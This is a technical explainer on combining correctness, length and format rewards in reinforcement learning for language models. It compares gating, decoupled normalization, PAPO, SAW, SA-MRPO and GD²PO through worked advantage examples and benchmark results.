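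A right answer can have a negative advantage even when it ranks above every wrong one. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen when auxiliary rewards are added to a correctness reward. In the earlier group of 16, decoupled normalization gave the unformatted right answer an advantage of −2.07. A correctness weight of 2.1 raises this to −0.23, above the wrong answers' −0.92, but training still makes the right answer less likely.

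### Lowering the length weight

Liu and colleagues tested weights on DeepSeek-R1-7B with the two mathematics rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight in steps. The table gives the results on AIME. Before this training, 85.6 percent of the model's AIME answers exceeded the length limit.

| Length weight | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit, summed | Over limit, GDPO |
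|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 54.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 53.8% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 54.7% | 4.9% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight changed the share of overlong answers by less than 1 point. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at least 95 percent of answers stayed within the limit. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points with summed normalization and 1.6 points with GDPO, each equivalent to one AIME problem or less.

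Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rewards' difference in difficulty, because the model maximizes the easier one almost regardless of its weight. Summed normalization is another reason, since the length weight cancels out in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong. GDPO keeps the weight in those groups, but a smaller weight still favours short answers. At a weight of 1, the 1.5-billion-parameter model came close to the maximum length reward within about the first 100 of the 500 steps. If the larger model learned at a similar pace, a smaller weight probably still had time to take full effect.

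### Gated rewards

A gated reward depends on another reward reaching a threshold t:

gated r₂ = r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

In the mathematics experiments, a gated length reward is 1 if the answer is both right and within the limit, and 0 otherwise.

This prevents a right answer from tying with a wrong one. A wrong answer can no longer earn the length reward, so the three remaining profiles have totals of 0, 1 and 2. In the first worked group of four, one right but unformatted answer tied with two well-formatted wrong ones at an advantage of 0.5. If the format reward is gated on correctness, the right answer gets 1.5 and the other three get −0.5 each.

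Gating also prevents the two rewards from cancelling each other out under decoupled normalization. Only correct answers can receive the gated reward, so it never correlates negatively with correctness.

Summing rewards before normalization still gives the same advantages to groups whose rewards differ only in scale, so the only right answer in a group of four gets 1.5 whether it is short or overlong. Normalizing each reward separately gives the overlong answer 1.5 and the short one 3, before the batch step.

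Liu and colleagues repeated their weight sweep with the gated length reward. These are the AIME results:

| Gated length weight | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit, summed | Over limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 57.7% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 56.0% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 57.7% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 57.7% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

At a weight of 1, gating raised AIME accuracy by 3.1 points with summed normalization and 4.6 with GDPO. It also let many more answers exceed the length limit, since short wrong answers no longer receive any reward. Liu and colleagues write that lowering the weight has a steadier effect with gating. That fits the summed normalization results well, but with GDPO almost all the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

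They also argue that summed normalization fails to turn the looser limit into meaningful accuracy gains. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, this holds at a weight of 1, where average accuracy stayed at 68.3 percent, but at a weight of 0.25 it reached 70.6 percent, close to GDPO's 71.2. At that weight, gating added nearly 2 points with either method, while decoupling added only about half a point. GDPO did achieve a better trade-off between accuracy and length. It averaged 70.4 percent with 4.9 percent of answers over the limit, whereas summed normalization reached that accuracy only with 17.1 percent over.

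Gating alone doesn't stop training from discouraging a right answer. Suppose six of eight answers are right and short, one is right but overlong, and one is wrong. The totals average 1.625, so summed normalization gives the overlong right answer −0.84. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, avoid this by recalculating the weight of the length reward for every group. Their length reward is zero for wrong answers and negative for right answers above an estimated best length. Its weight is

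share of wrong answers / (mean length reward − lowest length reward)

This puts the right answer with the largest penalty at the group mean, so its advantage is zero and no right answer has a negative advantage. The formula also sets the weight to zero when every answer is right, which removes the length signal from the problems where shortening is safest. In the *SmartThinker* experiments, answers became up to 52.6 percent shorter while accuracy improved.

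### What gating costs

A gated length or format reward is zero for every wrong answer, so it can't distinguish between answers in a group where all of them are wrong. If 5 percent of answers are right and 60 percent follow the format, the format reward differs between answers in 98 percent of groups of eight without gating, but in only 22 percent with it.

This matters most when the model has to learn the format first, because gating would withhold the reward that could help it produce its first right answers. Length and style rewards are safer to gate. If the correctness reward is graded, the developer can also lower the threshold so that partly right answers qualify.

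The missing signal can also help. If wrong answers cannot earn an auxiliary reward, that reward cannot determine the advantages in an all-wrong group, as it did in the Dark Room experiment. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) argues similarly for applying length rewards only to right answers. It claims that if wrong answers are penalized for length, their advantages grow without limit as their lengths converge. But the proof uses a group of two, where the advantages are always −0.71 and 0.71. It is still true that any difference in length, however small, produces full-size advantages.

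### Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation

In October 2026, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, proposed a way to keep the auxiliary signal from wrong answers without letting it outrank correctness. Their method, PAPO, normalizes the two rewards separately within each group. If c is the normalized correctness reward, a the normalized auxiliary reward and α the auxiliary weight, the combined value is

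c + αa, if c and a have the same sign or either is zero

c × (1 − tanh(α|a| / |c|)), if their signs differ

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches 1, so a conflicting auxiliary reward can shrink the correctness value almost to zero but cannot change its sign. PAPO then normalizes the combined values within the group again.

Yuan and colleagues prove that a rollout with a positive c always ranks above one with a negative c. If correctness is pass-or-fail, every right answer outranks every wrong answer in its group, whatever their auxiliary rewards. If correctness is graded, the guarantee is only that answers with above-average correctness for their group outrank those with below-average correctness. Style can still change the order of two above-average answers.

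The table shows the results of three methods on the earlier groups of eight and 16. All weights are 1, and the decoupled values leave out the batch step.

| Group and rollout | Decoupled | Decoupled, format gated | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8: correct only | 0.85 | 2.47 | 1.43 |
| 8: format only (six rollouts) | 0.19 | −0.35 | 0.13 |
| 8: neither | −1.97 | −0.35 | −2.20 |
| 16: correct only | −2.07 | 1.21 | −0.09 |
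| 16: both (three rollouts) | 1.93 | 3.69 | 2.01 |
| 16: format only (12 rollouts) | −0.31 | −1.02 | −0.49 |

In the group of 16, PAPO moves the unformatted right answer from last place to second, but its advantage is still slightly negative because subtracting the group mean turned a positive combined value negative. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and guarantee only the order after the last normalization. Gating gives the right answers a clearer signal in both groups, but it no longer separates the well-formatted wrong answers from the one that failed both checks.

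The guarantee doesn't apply when every answer is wrong. Then c is zero for all rollouts, the combined value is αa, and the last normalization cancels α, so lowering the auxiliary weight does not help. PAPO therefore enlarges small style differences in these groups just as summed normalization does. Yuan and colleagues count this remaining signal as an advantage over gating. That is true for a useful format reward, but not for a noisy or exploitable score.

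They trained Qwen3-8B on about 17,000 competition problems, with a length limit of 8,000 tokens and four rollouts per problem. They tested it on six benchmarks, once choosing the most likely token at every step and once sampling at random.

| Method | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Within limit | Accuracy, sampled | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
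| Summed | 51.0% | 81.2% | 52.5% | 96.9% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 52.3% | 97.7% |
| PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 60.0% | 89.9% |

PAPO is 7 to 9 points more accurate than the other trained models in both tests. With sampling, it loses its lead on length, and the other methods keep more answers within the limit. In a tool-use task that rewarded making few calls, PAPO reached 89.9 percent accuracy, compared with 87.7 for summed normalization and 86.9 for GDPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 81.1, 76.0 and 76.9 percent, respectively, although PAPO made slightly more calls.

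These experiments test how to prioritize correctness more than how to learn when correct answers are rare, because the 8-billion-parameter model already solved about half the mathematics problems before training. They also don't settle the comparison with gating, because Yuan and colleagues call GDPO a gating method but their training details mention only separate normalization of the two rewards.

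### Weights that change as rewards saturate

Two other methods lower a reward's weight as the model earns it more often. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, its standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, this is √((1 − p)/p), which falls as p rises. If all prompts are equally difficult and the rewards are summed before normalization, a reward's influence (its weight times its standard deviation) is proportional to 1 − p, the rate at which the model fails to earn it.

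SA-MRPO, by Wang and colleagues, normalizes each reward separately and multiplies the developer's weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the reward's batch average as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets the strength of the effect. At γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO.

The table shows the correctness weight divided by the format weight under both rules, for pass-or-fail rewards with equal starting weights. SA-MRPO uses γ = 0.75, as in the comparison below.

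| Success rates | SAW | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness 5%, format 60% | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Correctness 30%, format 95% | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Correctness 90%, format 20% | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Both rules help a sparse correctness reward, and still do once format is nearly perfect, when DARA's weights would favour format. SA-MRPO helps less at the start because it depends mainly on how close the easier reward is to its maximum. The last row shows that both rules move weight to format when format lags, so neither always puts correctness first.

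This happened when He and colleagues trained models to call tools. The graded correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while format was only starting to improve. SAW therefore sped up format learning and left the speed of correctness learning almost unchanged. A developer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but these have to be large enough to offset the shift toward format. SAW also depends on where a reward's scale starts. He and colleagues have to move the correctness range of −3 to 3 above zero, and they note that this compresses the coefficient of variation.

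Wang and colleagues derive how large γ, the strength of the saturation effect, must be to change the sign of a rollout's advantage when one reward favours the rollout and the other does not. The threshold is the logarithm of the ratio between the two weighted normalized rewards, divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two rewards' remaining room for improvement. In the group of 16, the unformatted right answer has normalized rewards of 1.68 for correctness and −3.75 for format. If the whole batch has the same success rates of 25 and 94 percent, any γ above 0.32 makes that answer's advantage positive.

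Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with two or three random seeds for each method. The length reward was graded and reached zero at 2,048 tokens. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| Summed | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 |
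| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO and SAW preserved correctness much better than GDPO, but their answers were about three-quarters longer, so part of their lead comes from putting less pressure on length. Weaker pressure on length cannot explain their lead over summed normalization, which produced answers of similar length and was at least 14 points less accurate. The gap between SA-MRPO and SAW is small compared with the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.7 points).

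In tool calling, where correctness was not the lagging reward, adding SAW's weights changed accuracy much less. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 32.6 to 33.5 percent for summed normalization and from 33.8 to 34.0 percent for GDPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SAW raised GDPO's accuracy from 35.6 to 36.6 percent but left summed normalization's almost unchanged from 36.3 percent. Without SAW, GDPO was less accurate than summed normalization on the larger model, unlike in the earlier tool-calling comparisons.

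Both rules can also treat an unreachable reward as one the model has yet to learn. If the model that scores style never gives more than 0.7 out of 1, SA-MRPO treats the remaining 0.3 as room for improvement and keeps the style reward's weight high. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nominal room for improvement can differ from what is achievable, and they found their method sensitive to corrupted rewards.

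### Removing rollouts with conflicting rewards

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, take a different approach and discard rollouts whose normalized rewards disagree. The strict version of the filter sets a rollout's advantage to zero if one reward is above the group average and another is below it. A softer version compares the size of the combined advantage with the total size of its parts:

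|w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …| / (|w₁z₁| + |w₂z₂| + …)

GD²PO keeps a rollout only if this ratio exceeds a threshold. It also multiplies each prompt's update by the share of that prompt's rollouts that pass the filter, on the grounds that fewer consistent rollouts give weaker evidence.

The strict filter can remove a rare right answer. In the group of eight, the only right answer is above average on correctness but below average on format, so the filter removes it and the model learns nothing from it. The filter also removes the six well-formatted wrong answers, leaving only the answer that failed both checks, at one-eighth of its usual weight.

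Changing the softer filter's threshold cannot solve this. With two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards, correct-only and format-only rollouts in the same group always have the same ratio. Here it is 0.21 for both, so the filter either keeps the right answer together with the six wrong ones or drops them all. A larger correctness weight can separate them, but the filter itself protects only rollouts on which the rewards agree, without giving priority to correctness or to whichever reward lags.

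The *GD²PO* experiments showed gains over GDPO in tool calling and in balancing helpfulness with safety. Later tests by other researchers did not confirm an advantage. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues measured tool-calling accuracy of 50.1 percent for the strict filter and 50.4 percent for GDPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, they measured 53.9 percent for the filter and 53.7 percent for GDPO. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics comparison, GD²PO was 3 points less accurate than GDPO.

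*GPDPO* (October 2026) tries to recover what the filter discards by using Pareto comparisons, in which one answer beats another only if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. In the group of eight, the right answer would beat the one that failed both checks, so it could contribute to training again. Over steps 151 to 200 of one run, the average correctness reward was 1.63 with GPDPO, 1.42 with GRPO and 1.40 with GD²PO. But a Pareto comparison cannot rank an unformatted right answer against a well-formatted wrong one, because each is better on one reward. To put the right answer first, the developer still has to specify that correctness matters more.
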